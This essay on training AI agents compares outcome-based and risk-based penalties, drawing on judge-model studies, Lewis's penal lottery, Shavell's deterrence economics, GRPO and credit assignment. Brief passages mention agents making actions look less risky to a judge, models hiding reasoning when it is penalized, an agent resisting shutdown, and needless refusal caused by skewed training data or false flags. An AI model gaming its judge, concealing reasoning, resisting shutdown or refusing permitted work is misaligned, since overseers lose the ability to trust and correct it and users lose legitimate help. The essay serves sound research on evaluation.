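More recent models behaved differently in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Jhang took 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked models how likely each outcome was. In a separate call, Jhang told the model that the outcome had occurred, then asked it to set this aside and make the prediction from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities on average when told the outcome,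 whereas a person with hindsight bias would give higher ones.

Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside, and Flash's, in its high-effort setting, were 0.9 points higher. Both differences were below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. The models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome, though Jhang doesn't claim to have found the cause. The models were estimating probabilities, and a judge could estimate those correctly and still penalize an agent more because a loss occurred.

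In *trajectory-judge*, an experiment on carelessness in agents, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk and created 400 runs, 100 of them correct and 300 with a single fault inserted. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent refunds the full price of an order without checking whether the customer is entitled to it. Half the time the full price is the right amount, and half the time the customer gets too much. A 14-billion-parameter judge, told to check every step, flagged all 50 of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

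This is encouraging because the judge caught the skipped check even when the refund was correct. But Mohammadi wasn't testing for luck, and the orders differed between the two halves, so they don't show the same decision with different outcomes. Because the judge flagged every case, the results also can't show whether it would have penalized the harmful ones more heavily.

Across all the fault types, the study's judge flagged 98% of faults that spoiled the result and 77% of faults that didn't. This gap reflects the kinds of fault in each group rather than leniency when no harm followed. The harmless group contained 50 runs in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply, and the judge missed most of those. On faults that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 100% in both groups. A test for outcome bias therefore has to compare the same fault with different results.

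An AI judge may also fail to notice the damage. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had language models judge whether agents using websites caused unintended side effects in 292 trajectories, and compared their answers with expert labels. The judges scored between 27% and 34% on F1, a measure that combines the share of side effects a judge catches with the share of its reports that are correct. Only 19 trajectories had side effects, so these figures are rough. Damage that a judge overlooks can't bias its verdict, but the judge also can't apply a penalty that depends on that damage.

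### Scoring without the ending

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that telling a judge to ignore the outcome would keep it from affecting the judgment. They asked two models to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about race and gender. They then measured, in log-odds, how far each model's answers with this information were from its answers without it. A value of 0 would mean that the answers were the same.

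| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, after reading the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the average gaps between groups, but each instruction moved the answers further from those of a model that hadn't been given the information. Giving the redacted question to a fresh copy of the model worked. Both models are now old, and none of the scenarios involved judging someone on an outcome. Still, withholding a result is easy for a developer and doesn't depend on the judge's ability to forget it.

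For the backup example, the developer would show the judge the agent's instructions, everything it had read, its reasoning and the deletion command, and stop before the tool's response. *Counsel* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which the judge assesses each step using only the information the agent had at that point.

Earlier results should stay visible, because they are part of the agent's evidence. If an agent learns that its first unchecked deletion destroyed somebody's files, a second unchecked deletion is worse.

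The judge needs to see the later steps to assess some behavior, such as how an agent responds to a denied deletion and whether it tells the owner about a loss. The developer can ask for a separate judgment of this behavior after the judge has fixed its score for the original decision, because a judge that has read the ending can no longer score that decision without knowing the outcome. The instructions for the second judgment can also limit what a result may excuse. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) counts a denied call as an unsafe attempt if the operation was unauthorized or unsafe in itself, even if the agent later takes a defensive step.

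Outcomes can also influence a judge's verdicts through the way a developer prepares the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) improves a judge's written instructions by comparing its verdicts with what happened in each run. This makes sense when the question is whether the agent completed its task, because judges tend to believe agents that describe a failure as a success. But suppose a developer used losses in the same way to improve a judge of carelessness. If one in every 1,000 unchecked deletions caused a loss, the other 999 would count as evidence that skipping the check is fine.

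Instead of hiding the outcome, a developer can show the judge both endings, keeping every step up to the deletion and changing only what follows. One version reveals spare copies and the other a permanent loss. Kneer and Machery's results suggest that people would mostly treat the two alike, but this is untested in language models. The judge must also be allowed to declare a tie. In a method like MOSAIC, which compares attempts in pairs, a judge forced to pick a winner could base its choice only on luck, and the lucky run would get a higher reward for identical conduct.

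Such pairs are also a way to test a judge that sees one trajectory at a time. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), which found that judges rate an identical answer differently depending on the surrounding context, recommends comparing scores with and without that context. For outcomes, the developer would score the two versions of each of $n$ decisions in separate calls and average the difference:

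$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[S(\text{lucky}_i) - S(\text{unlucky}_i)\big].$$

A judge with ordinary outcome bias would have a positive $G$, and one that shared the attitude of Stuart and Kneer's participants toward robots would have a negative one. A value near 0 doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that gives every trajectory the same score would also have one. For example, Mohammadi's smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 98% of the faults that left the result intact, 100% of those that spoiled it, and all 100 correct runs. The test therefore needs a third version of each decision, in which the agent checks the folder before deleting it. A good judge would score that version above the other two.

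## When a penalty on outcomes teaches the same as a penalty on risk

A developer whose judge ignores luck could still decide to penalize only the deletions that destroy something. The careless agent would then go unpenalized 999 times in 1,000 and receive a very large penalty once. Over enough runs, this might teach it the same thing as a small penalty every time. David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, gave a similar defence of the way criminal law treats failed attempts, though he didn't quite believe it.

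### Dee, Dum and the short straw

Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy. Both want to kill, both try equally hard and neither has an excuse, but Dee hits and Dum misses. The law puts Dee to death and gives Dum a short prison sentence. Lewis asked how that could be just.

He found the usual answers inadequate. Punishing success more harshly may satisfy an angry public, but that makes it prudent rather than just. It may discourage a man who has missed from trying again, but so would a separate penalty for each attempt. It is also unjust to punish success more harshly because it suggests determination. Even if a criminal's age were better evidence of determination, it would be unjust to give older criminals longer sentences for that reason.

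Lewis suggested instead that the law already punishes Dee and Dum equally, because it exposes both to a risk of death. He called a punishment of this kind a penal lottery. Decimation is an old example, in which an army punished a mutinous regiment by giving each soldier a one-in-ten chance of execution. Six cases lead from an open lottery to the law we have:

1. The court sentences each attempter to a risk equal to the one he imposed. A man who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means death.
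2. An official draws the straws in secret before the trial and reveals the result only if the court convicts.
3. The official announces the result immediately.
4. Those who draw a long straw serve a short prison sentence, so that people take the trial seriously even when they know the defendant has won.
5. A reenactment of the crime replaces the straws. If the stand-in victim dies, the criminal loses.
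6. The crime serves as its own reenactment. If the real victim dies, the criminal loses.

Lewis claimed that no step makes a significant difference to justice. In the last case, the victim's death is both the harm the crime did and the criminal's short straw, and he thought this leads people to believe Dee is guiltier than Dum. If every victim faced an even chance of dying, the court could run the same lottery in reverse by executing the criminals whose victims survived.

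So our practice is just if a penal lottery is just. The case for the lottery is that everyone convicted of the same crime faces the same odds, and we already use lotteries to share out burdens that we can't divide. Equal sentences don't guarantee equal suffering anyway, since a cheerful prisoner suffers less than a gloomy one. The case against it is that some convicts die while equally guilty ones go free, because the court chose to leave the outcome to chance. Lewis thought the case for the lottery was stronger but that the lottery was somehow still unjust. He wrote of the existing practice, "Most likely it isn't [just], but I don't understand why not."

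Pomona College's *Attempts and Lotteries* (2020) identifies two ways to resist his argument. One can deny that Dee and Dum are equally guilty, as Moore would, or one can say that the punishment is the suffering itself, not the risk of it. The second seems closer to how people think, since few would say that a soldier who survived a decimation had received the same punishment as the man next to him who was killed.

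This unfairness between offenders matters less in training, because penalties on two runs of one model change the same parameters. So a developer can set it aside and compare what penalties on outcomes and penalties on risk teach the model.

### A reenactment with the wrong odds

A simulated run is much like the reenactment in Lewis's fifth case, except that nobody has to volunteer to play the victim. But a reenactment is a fair lottery only if the stand-in faces the same risk as the original victim. In a simulation, the designer decides how often a large folder holds the only backup, and may have no reason to choose 1 in 1,000. A designer who wants to see accidents will put backups in many folders, while one who only needs to fill a disk may put them in none.

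| Share of simulated folders that hold the only backup | Average outcome-based penalty for an unchecked deletion |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 |

The developer can correct for this by setting the penalty for each simulated loss to $1000 \times p/q$, where $p$ is the real probability and $q$ is the simulated one. When half the simulated folders hold a backup, the penalty is 2 units instead of 1,000, and the average returns to 1. No correction is possible if $q$ is zero, because there are no losses to penalize.

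To make the correction, the developer has to decide what $p$ means. Lewis listed four options: objective risk, evidence-relative risk, belief-relative risk, and the reasonable estimate of an observer with the best feasible instruments. His court could avoid choosing because a perfect reenactment matches all four, but a developer has to enter a number. The 1 in 1,000 in the backup example is evidence-relative.

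### Fines for acts and fines for harm

Economists have compared the two kinds of penalty by their effects on behaviour, leaving aside what offenders deserve. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would then treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1,000 fine like a certain fine of $1.

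In Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), a person considers doing something that has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The state can charge him $1,000 if the harm occurs, or $100 for the act regardless. Either rule leads him to act only when his benefit exceeds $100. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, also find that the two rules deter equally in a simple model, but that sanctions on acts punish more people. For the unchecked deletion, a thousand small penalties would replace one large one. Holding a trial for each would be expensive, but a judge model can score every run.

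People may not care only about averages. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its size. Lewis doubts that such evidence applies to lotteries, because a criminal may see escaping conviction as a test of his own skill or his lawyer's.

The two rules also require different information. A state that charges for harm only has to measure the damage, while one that charges for an act has to estimate how likely the damage was and how bad it would have been. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, therefore favours sanctions on harm when the state knows much less about a danger than the person who creates it. If the state can't tell how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, an injury is at least some evidence of the danger. When the state knows more, as it might about an insecticide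 that causes cancer, he favours intervening earlier. A developer who can read whole trajectories and compare losses across thousands of runs will often have more information about the danger than the agent had.

Sanctions on harm work badly when the offender can't pay in full. Suppose an act brings a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. A fine imposed only after the harm won't deter anyone who has less than 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. A fine of 100 for the act, imposed whether or not harm follows, will deter anyone who has at least 50. The gap between the penalties needed widens as the harm becomes rarer. Skipping the check saves the backup agent 0.01 units, so an outcome-based penalty has to exceed 10 units to make carelessness unprofitable, while a risk-based one has to exceed 0.01.

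Fines also must be larger when offenders may escape detection. According to FindLaw, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, so if the state detects a $1,000 harm a quarter of the time, the fine should be $4,000. By the same rule, a judge that catches only one unchecked deletion in four should impose a penalty of 4 units for each one it catches.

This helps explain why criminal law punishes attempts while civil law generally ignores carelessness that hurts nobody. Shavell argues that criminals often escape punishment, so punishing failed attempts as well as completed crimes adds useful deterrence. It also takes little extra policing, because the police are already looking for people who do harm. A person who negligently leaves a live wire exposed at a playground usually can't avoid a lawsuit if a child is hurt, so the threat of paying for the injury should be enough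 to deter carelessness.

Shavell also warns against fines that only take away the offender's gain. If an act brings a gain of $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm, a court that estimates the gain at $950 and fines that amount leaves the offender with a $50 profit. This is a reason not to use the smallest positive penalty for the unchecked deletion, slightly more than 0.01 units, since slightly underestimating the gain from skipping the check would make skipping it worthwhile again.

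In *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990), Shavell concluded that a court with full information about a deliberate attempt can impose the same sanction as for causing the harm. A court with less information should try to find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. In the foiled-intent variant, that means estimating how often the system would have granted permission.

### Two penalties with one average

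The economists' result has a counterpart in training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use sample runs to estimate a policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change a model's parameters to raise its average reward.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(t)$ the probability that a run produces trajectory $t$, which ends just before the result of the risky action comes back. Let $g(t) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t)$, the direction in parameter space that makes $t$ more likely. Let $H$ be 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't, $p(t)$ the probability of harm given $t$, and $L$ the size of the loss. The outcome-based penalty is $LH$ and the risk-based penalty is $L\,p(t)$. A penalty $P$ changes the parameters by an amount proportional to $-P\,g(t)$, so the two penalties have the same average effect on the parameters if $P\,g(t)$ has the same average under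 both.

It does. Once $t$ is fixed, so are $L$ and $g(t)$, and the only thing still uncertain is $H$, whose average is $p(t)$. Averaging first over outcomes and then over trajectories gives

$$E[L H\, g(t)] = E\big[L\, g(t)\, E[H \mid t]\big] = E[L\, p(t)\, g(t)].$$

The outcome-based penalty is noisier, however. Take any one component $g_k$ of $g$. The variance of $L H g_k$ is the average variance that remains once the trajectory is known, plus the variance between trajectories:

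$$\mathrm{Var}(L H g_k) = E\big[L^2\, p(t)\,(1-p(t))\, g_k(t)^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(L\, p(t)\, g_k(t)\big).$$

The last term is the variance under the risk-based penalty. The term before it can't be negative, so the variance under the outcome-based penalty is at least as large. It is larger whenever some trajectory that affects the update leaves the outcome uncertain.

For the unchecked deletion, $p = 0.001$ and $L = 1{,}000$, so both penalties average 1 unit per risky run. The risk-based penalty is 1 every time. The outcome-based penalty has a standard deviation of

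$$1000 \times \sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 31.6.$$

The chance that 1,000 risky runs include no harm is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. In that case the agent receives no penalty but still saves 0.01 units per run by skipping the check, so training makes it more careless. A developer would need about 100,000 risky runs to estimate the average penalty with a standard error of 0.1.

Exaggerating the odds in simulation can make the penalty less variable. If half the simulated folders hold a backup and the developer corrects the penalty to 2 units, the average penalty is still 1, but the standard deviation falls from 31.6 to 1. However, to make that correction the developer must already have an estimate of $p$, which an outcome-based penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

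### When scores depend on the group

The proof assumes that the algorithm uses the penalties as they are, and some widely used algorithms don't. Like the Shanghai team's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task. It replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

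Suppose an agent does eight runs, skips the check in four of them, and is rewarded only for safety. With a risk-based penalty, the careless runs get −1 and the careful ones 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalized scores are −1 and +1. With an outcome-based penalty, all eight rewards are 0 if no loss occurs, so they don't distinguish careless runs from careful ones. If one run destroys the records, its reward is −1,000, the mean is −125 and the standard deviation is about 331.

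| Penalty and result | Careless runs | Careful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based, whatever happens | −1 each | +1 each |
| Outcome-based, no loss | 0 each | 0 each |
| Outcome-based, one loss | −2.65 for the run with the loss, +0.38 for the other three | +0.38 each |

After a loss, the algorithm discourages the unlucky run and encourages the three careless runs that got lucky exactly as much as the careful ones. No loss occurs in $0.999^4 \approx 99.6\%$ of such groups. Over many groups, a careless run's score averages about −0.0015 under the outcome-based penalty and −1 under the risk-based one, so the two penalties no longer teach the same thing even on average.

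The severity of the loss also has no effect under either penalty, because multiplying every reward by the same number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

The results are worse when safety isn't the only reward. Suppose the careless runs also earn the 0.01 units they save by skipping the check. If no loss occurs, their reward is 0.01 and the careful runs get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this difference, so the careless runs score +1 and the careful ones −1. No loss occurs in 99.6% of groups, and the rare losses do little to offset this because the division also limits how negative their scores can be. A careless run's score therefore averages about +0.99. Under a risk-based penalty with the same average, its reward would be 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 and its score −1, so training would discourage skipping the check instead of encouraging it.

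Some versions of the algorithm subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, subtracting the mean reduces the average update by an eighth under either penalty, so the two again have the same average effect, and severity affects the update. The outcome-based penalty also has extra variance again.

### Caps and bad estimates

Developers often cap rewards so that one extreme score can't disrupt training. A cap of 10 units reduces the outcome-based penalty from 1,000 to 10 and its average from 1 to 0.01, which equals what the agent saves by skipping the check. With a cap of 1, the average penalty falls to 0.001, so the agent gains by skipping the check. Neither cap reduces the risk-based penalty of 1 unit. An agent with a capped penalty is like Shavell's offender who can't pay in full, except that a developer can't add a prison sentence to make up the difference.

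The risk-based penalty depends on someone's estimate of $p$, which can be wrong. If the judge wrongly puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a million, the penalty is 0.001 units, the agent learns to skip the check, and more runs won't correct the error. If the judge treats every folder of temporary files as dangerous, the agent may learn to leave them alone. Shavell describes a similar "chilling effect" on desirable acts when sanctions exceed the harm. An agent could also learn to make its actions look less risky to the judge than they are.

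An imperfect estimate of risk can still be better than waiting for losses. Suppose the judge estimates the risk at twice its true value and sets a penalty of 2 units instead of 1, an error of 1. A developer who averages the losses from $n$ risky runs has a typical error of $31.6/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below 1 only after about 1,000 runs. For smaller batches, the judge's estimate is usually more accurate. Once a batch is larger than that, the developer can use the more accurate record of losses to correct the judge's estimates.

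The judge may not need a precise estimate of the risk if it uses a fault-based rule, which Shavell also considers. People then pay only for acts whose expected harm exceeds their benefit, so the judge only has to decide whether the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000, the point at which a check becomes worth making. It could underestimate a 1-in-1,000 risk fiftyfold and still reach the right verdict. An excessive penalty would also do less damage, because the rule exempts reasonable risks. But the judge still has to identify those risks correctly, or a large penalty will deter the agent from taking them.

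### Telling skill from luck

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. Some methods explicitly try to separate skill from luck.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with children she has just met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a simple algorithm makes everything Alice did more likely. Algorithms usually subtract a baseline, the result expected before the action, but that doesn't help here because Alice didn't know how good Megan was and had reason to expect an even match.

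Mesnard and colleagues include in the baseline some facts that became known later. With Megan on her side, Alice could expect to win, so the baseline is close to 1 and she gets almost no credit. The later information must not depend on what Alice did, given what she knew at the time, or the baseline would cancel the effect of her play. They proved that under this condition the average update stays the same and the adjusted result has no higher variance than with an ordinary baseline.

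For the backup agent, the relevant fact is whether the folder held the only backup. Suppose the agent skips the check half the time and faces an outcome-based penalty. When the folder did hold the backup, the baseline is −500, so a careless run scores −500 and a careful one +500, and the agent learns something from the disasters it avoided. The variance of the scores falls from about 500 to 250. But 999 times in 1,000 the folder held nothing important, and both kinds of run score 0. Under a risk-based penalty with an ordinary baseline, the variance would be only 0.25, and the agent would learn from every run.

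*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this approach. Its method replays a trajectory with some actions changed, keeping the same chance events wherever the replay still matches the original. It then divides the difference in results among the actions using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint result among its contributors.

They tested it in a small artificial environment where the agent makes 100 choices, the first of which selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last choice decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a simulated coin toss decides the reward, and the agent's later choices make no difference. Without noise in the rewards, several older methods did as well or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others,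 and two standard algorithms failed. Their method used twice as many simulated steps per attempt but needed at most a quarter as many attempts. These test environments are far simpler than anything a language model agent works in.

Despite their names, these methods don't turn an outcome-based penalty into a risk-based one. Li and colleagues prove that their redistributed rewards produce the same average update as the original rewards. An action gets credit for what it changed in the circumstances that actually held, so Alice gets little credit for a lucky win. Likewise, a careless deletion gets no blame when copies existed elsewhere, because checking first would have led to the same result. The methods could still help when a judge gives one risk-based penalty for a long run, by directing it to the unchecked deletion instead of spreading it over the hundred harmless commands before it.

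### Penalizing only what the agent caused

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) proposes penalizing an agent for a bad outcome only if its action actually caused it, which is almost the opposite of a risk-based penalty.

In Herlau's example, a camper can choose a safe site, worth 10 points, or an unsafe one, worth 20. The unsafe site is worth more because it is easier to reach, but camping there will set the forest on fire. The camper loses 100 points if the forest burns. A nearby pyromaniac will burn it down whatever the camper does, so the safe site leads to 10 − 100 = −90 points and the unsafe one to 20 − 100 = −80. A standard learning algorithm learned to burn down the forest.

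Herlau's version penalizes the camper only for the fire he causes. A simple test of causation would clear him, because the forest would have burned without him. Herlau's more elaborate definition counts the unsafe campfire as a cause because it would have determined whether the forest burned if the pyromaniac had done nothing. The program also estimates how much the agent's choices influenced each cause, and reduces the blame for causes the agent couldn't influence. It assigned a blame factor of 0.989 to the unsafe campfire and 0.002 to the pyromaniac's fire, and the agent learned to camp safely.

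On its own, this rule would never penalize the lucky agent in the backup example, because the agent caused no loss. Herlau doesn't claim to have captured all of morality, and suggests intention as a subject for later work.

But the camping example also exposes a flaw in the risk-based penalty as defined above. The forest burns with probability 1 whichever site the camper chooses, so the penalty $L\,p(t)$ is 100 at both and gives the camper no reason to choose the safe one. Two agents that are each sure the other will delete a folder are in the same position. Lewis addressed a similar problem in a footnote, explaining that the relevant risk is the victim's risk of being killed by the criminal's act, not of dying from any cause.

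A developer can make the same change. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent's action causes the loss and 0 otherwise, and let $c(t)$ be the probability that $C = 1$ given the trajectory. Replacing $H$ with $C$ in the proof shows that penalties of $LC$ and $L\,c(t)$ have the same average effect, and that the second is less noisy. The second penalty applies to the lucky agent, which ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a loss, and to an agent that deletes a folder another agent was about to delete. Estimating $c(t)$ requires a causal model, which Herlau assumes the designer can supply. Building one is fairly easy for a disk that logs every command, but much harder for malicious software on a public registry, where the damage depends on what strangers install.

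## Which objections to punishment apply to training

A court that fined people in proportion to the risks they took would penalize many who had hurt nobody. It would need a strong justification, because punishment deliberately imposes hardship and expresses blame. A training signal need not do either. A developer who gives an agent a low score for deleting something without checking wants later versions to check first, and doesn't have to believe that the agent deserves anything.

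Courts also try to change what people do, but mostly through threats, which work only on those who know about them and care about the consequences. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Developers could try to give them such values, but an agent that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that capable agents already respond to incentives, and that legal penalties will influence agents that learn of them and have goals the penalties would obstruct.

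Training doesn't depend on who is right about this. The algorithm changes the parameters whether or not the agent minds a low score, and in methods such as GRPO the score doesn't appear in the text that the agent reads. There isn't even a fixed difference between penalizing carelessness and rewarding care. GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average, so adding the same amount $b$ to every reward has no effect:

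$$(r_i + b) - \text{mean}(r + b) = r_i - \text{mean}(r).$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so scoring careless runs at −1 and careful ones at 0 changes the model in the same way as scoring them at 0 and +1. Most workers, by contrast, would see a difference between paying a $100 fine and missing a $100 bonus.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Legal persons have both rights and duties, but the law can assign the two separately. It protects children, for instance, while demanding less of them than of adults. Conversely, an AI agent could have duties to others but no rights of its own. They say that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract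 its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Some writers want developers to design agents that obey the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, instead of relying only on sanctions afterwards. They borrow a comparison with speed bumps, which slow drivers down without anyone catching and fining them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that agents that accepted the law as a standard for their own conduct would tend to comply even without the threat of sanctions.

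This approach also reduces the need to establish what an agent was thinking. A person commits the offence of deceptive business practice only if they make a false statement knowingly or recklessly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent would effectively comply with that law if it never made false or misleading statements to obtain someone's property. One could instead ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm, which is close to the objective standard Ayres and Balkin propose.

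A developer can give an agent a low score and retrain it, but still owe a customer compensation for lost records. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and they would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it.

All of this is easier to accept if AI systems have no interests of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open. They also acknowledge that the law has treated enslaved people as having duties but no rights, and they reject that history as a model.

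Some philosophers think training itself might do harm. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Moret identifies two main risks to AI welfare: overly restrictive constraints on AI systems' behaviour, and reinforcement learning that conflicts with their own goals. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports Long, Sebo and Sims's argument that safety and welfare may be in tension, partly because many standard safety tests deceive the model about its situation. Experts don't agree that the two must conflict. The survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records the view that they must, alongside the suggestion that some measures, such as giving AI systems property rights, could serve both.

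If training did harm a model, the developer would be imposing a hardship, and objections based on desert would apply again. The harm would have to come from what training does to the model's goals, or from the process itself. It could hardly come from a penalty being a negative number, since adding a constant to every reward can make it positive. Nobody knows whether training causes any such harm, but a developer can take the easy precaution of training no more than the change in behaviour requires. Risk-based penalties help with this, because their lower variance lets an agent learn from fewer runs.

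### Desert, equality and notice

People who object to punishing unrealized harm often say that the offender doesn't deserve it. They assume that a hardship must be justified by what the person did. If a low score in training isn't a hardship, it needs no such justification, just as a piano teacher needs none for asking a pupil to repeat a passage.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises a version of this objection that is specific to AI. It argues that punishing a whole model would fall disproportionately on "innocent" instances, meaning copies that did nothing wrong. But if a model skips the check in 40% of runs, the other 60% come from the same parameters and the same habit, so training that lowers the rate corrects the habit without punishing the careful runs. The objection has more force when the training damages something unrelated. Customers who use the model to translate letters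 have a fair complaint if it translates worse after being trained in response to another copy deleting a folder.

Equality matters in court because someone who gets a longer sentence than another person who did the same thing has a grievance. Two models can differ in how much correction they need, as Mythos 5 and the others did in Anthropic's replays. Giving one of them more training seems no more unfair than giving one pupil more practice. Inconsistent scoring is still a fault, but only because models learn badly from it.

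The objection about fair notice is harder to dismiss. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as someone with a criminal record, because she hadn't known of the duty and nothing in her situation would have led her to ask about it. Lack of notice before training isn't a good objection to penalizing a model, since training is one of the ways it learns rules, but a penalty can only teach the model a distinction it is able to draw.

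Suppose deleting a certain folder is permitted in nine tasks out of ten, but the only record of which tasks permit it is in a file the agent can't open. All ten tasks look the same to the agent, so penalizing the forbidden deletion makes deletion less likely in the nine permitted cases too. The agent can learn to ask if the simulated environment lets it ask somebody, and otherwise it can only learn to refuse. A developer should therefore make sure that the agent could have found out what the rule required, whether or not fairness demands it.

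The objection to punishing thoughts also becomes a practical one in training. Courts don't punish intentions that nobody acts on, partly because people are entitled to the privacy of their own minds. A model may have no such entitlement, but penalizing its stated reasoning may teach it to conceal that reasoning, which is a good argument for scoring its actions instead.

### Scenarios built to tempt

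English courts can stop a prosecution if the police brought about the crime. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords considered two undercover drug operations. In one, an officer telephoned a man and asked for heroin, which he readily supplied, and the Lords let his conviction stand. In the other, officers sold a man cheap cigarettes and kept asking him for heroin until he got them some. The Lords thought the trial judge had good reason to stop that case.

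The objection to entrapment is partly that the state shouldn't lure people into crimes and then punish them, especially people who might otherwise never have offended. This objection doesn't apply to training that exposes an AI agent to a simulated temptation and scores its response, because the agent harms nobody and isn't imprisoned. If the agent would never have met the temptation in deployment, the training was unnecessary but not unjust. The best reply is that the developer has deceived the agent, which would matter morally if the agent had interests.

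A training scenario can misrepresent ordinary use even if it treats nobody unfairly. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, June 2026) presents a training method that used 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. Sensitive tasks are legitimate but involve private data, powerful tools or a high-risk field. Harmful tasks made up 85% of the total, a far higher share than most agents will meet at work.

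To see why this matters, suppose that the phrase "delete everything" appears in every harmful request and in one benign request in ten. (These figures are invented.) Among the 2,000 harmful and 118 benign tasks, a request with that phrase is harmful with probability

$$\frac{2000}{2000 + 11.8} \approx 99.4\%.$$

If only one request in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 1\%.$$

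An agent that learned to refuse whenever it saw the phrase would be right 99% of the time in training but only 1% of the time in use. The sensitive tasks help a little, but even if all 235 contained the phrase, refusing would still be right 89% of the time in training. If the harm is grave enough, refusing may be sensible even when it is right only 1% of the time, but the agent has had no chance to learn that trade-off. The developer can reweight the tasks, as with circumstantial luck, if the training set contains enough ordinary ones.

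### Wrong verdicts

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Such ratios make sense because a wrongful conviction does terrible wrong to a person. In training, the fairness of a wrong verdict matters little, but its effect can matter more than in court because it reaches every copy of the model rather than mainly one defendant.

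Random mistakes in assigning penalties often do no more than slow learning. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unchecked deletions and wrongly flags 30% of properly checked ones, and each flag carries a penalty of 1 unit. The average penalty is 0.9 for an unchecked deletion and 0.3 for a checked one, so the agent still does better by checking.

However, the agent can also refuse the job and leave the folder alone. If the judge never flags refusal, the agent loses 0.31 units on average by checking and deleting (0.3 from false flags and 0.01 for the check) and nothing by refusing. It does best by refusing unless the reward for freeing the space exceeds 0.31 units. An innocent person who fears a wrongful conviction might give up a lawful business for the same reason. This is overdeterrence, and its counterpart in training is needless refusal. Unlike the objection from desert, the objection that bad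 penalties overdeter applies fully to training.

### What RUBAS gained and lost

Loye and colleagues wanted to make agents safer without making them refuse everything. GPT-5.1 wrote the tasks, with 805 simulated tools to draw on, and a checklist for grading each one. The checklist can cover which tools the agent calls, the arguments (inputs) it gives them, its reply to the user and its helpfulness. Ordinary code checks almost every item, and a judge model decides only whether a reply is a refusal. Each of the four dimensions gets a score from −1 to 1, and a weighted average of these scores supplies most of the reward. The weights depend on the kind of task:

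| Dimension | Harmful tasks | Sensitive tasks | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

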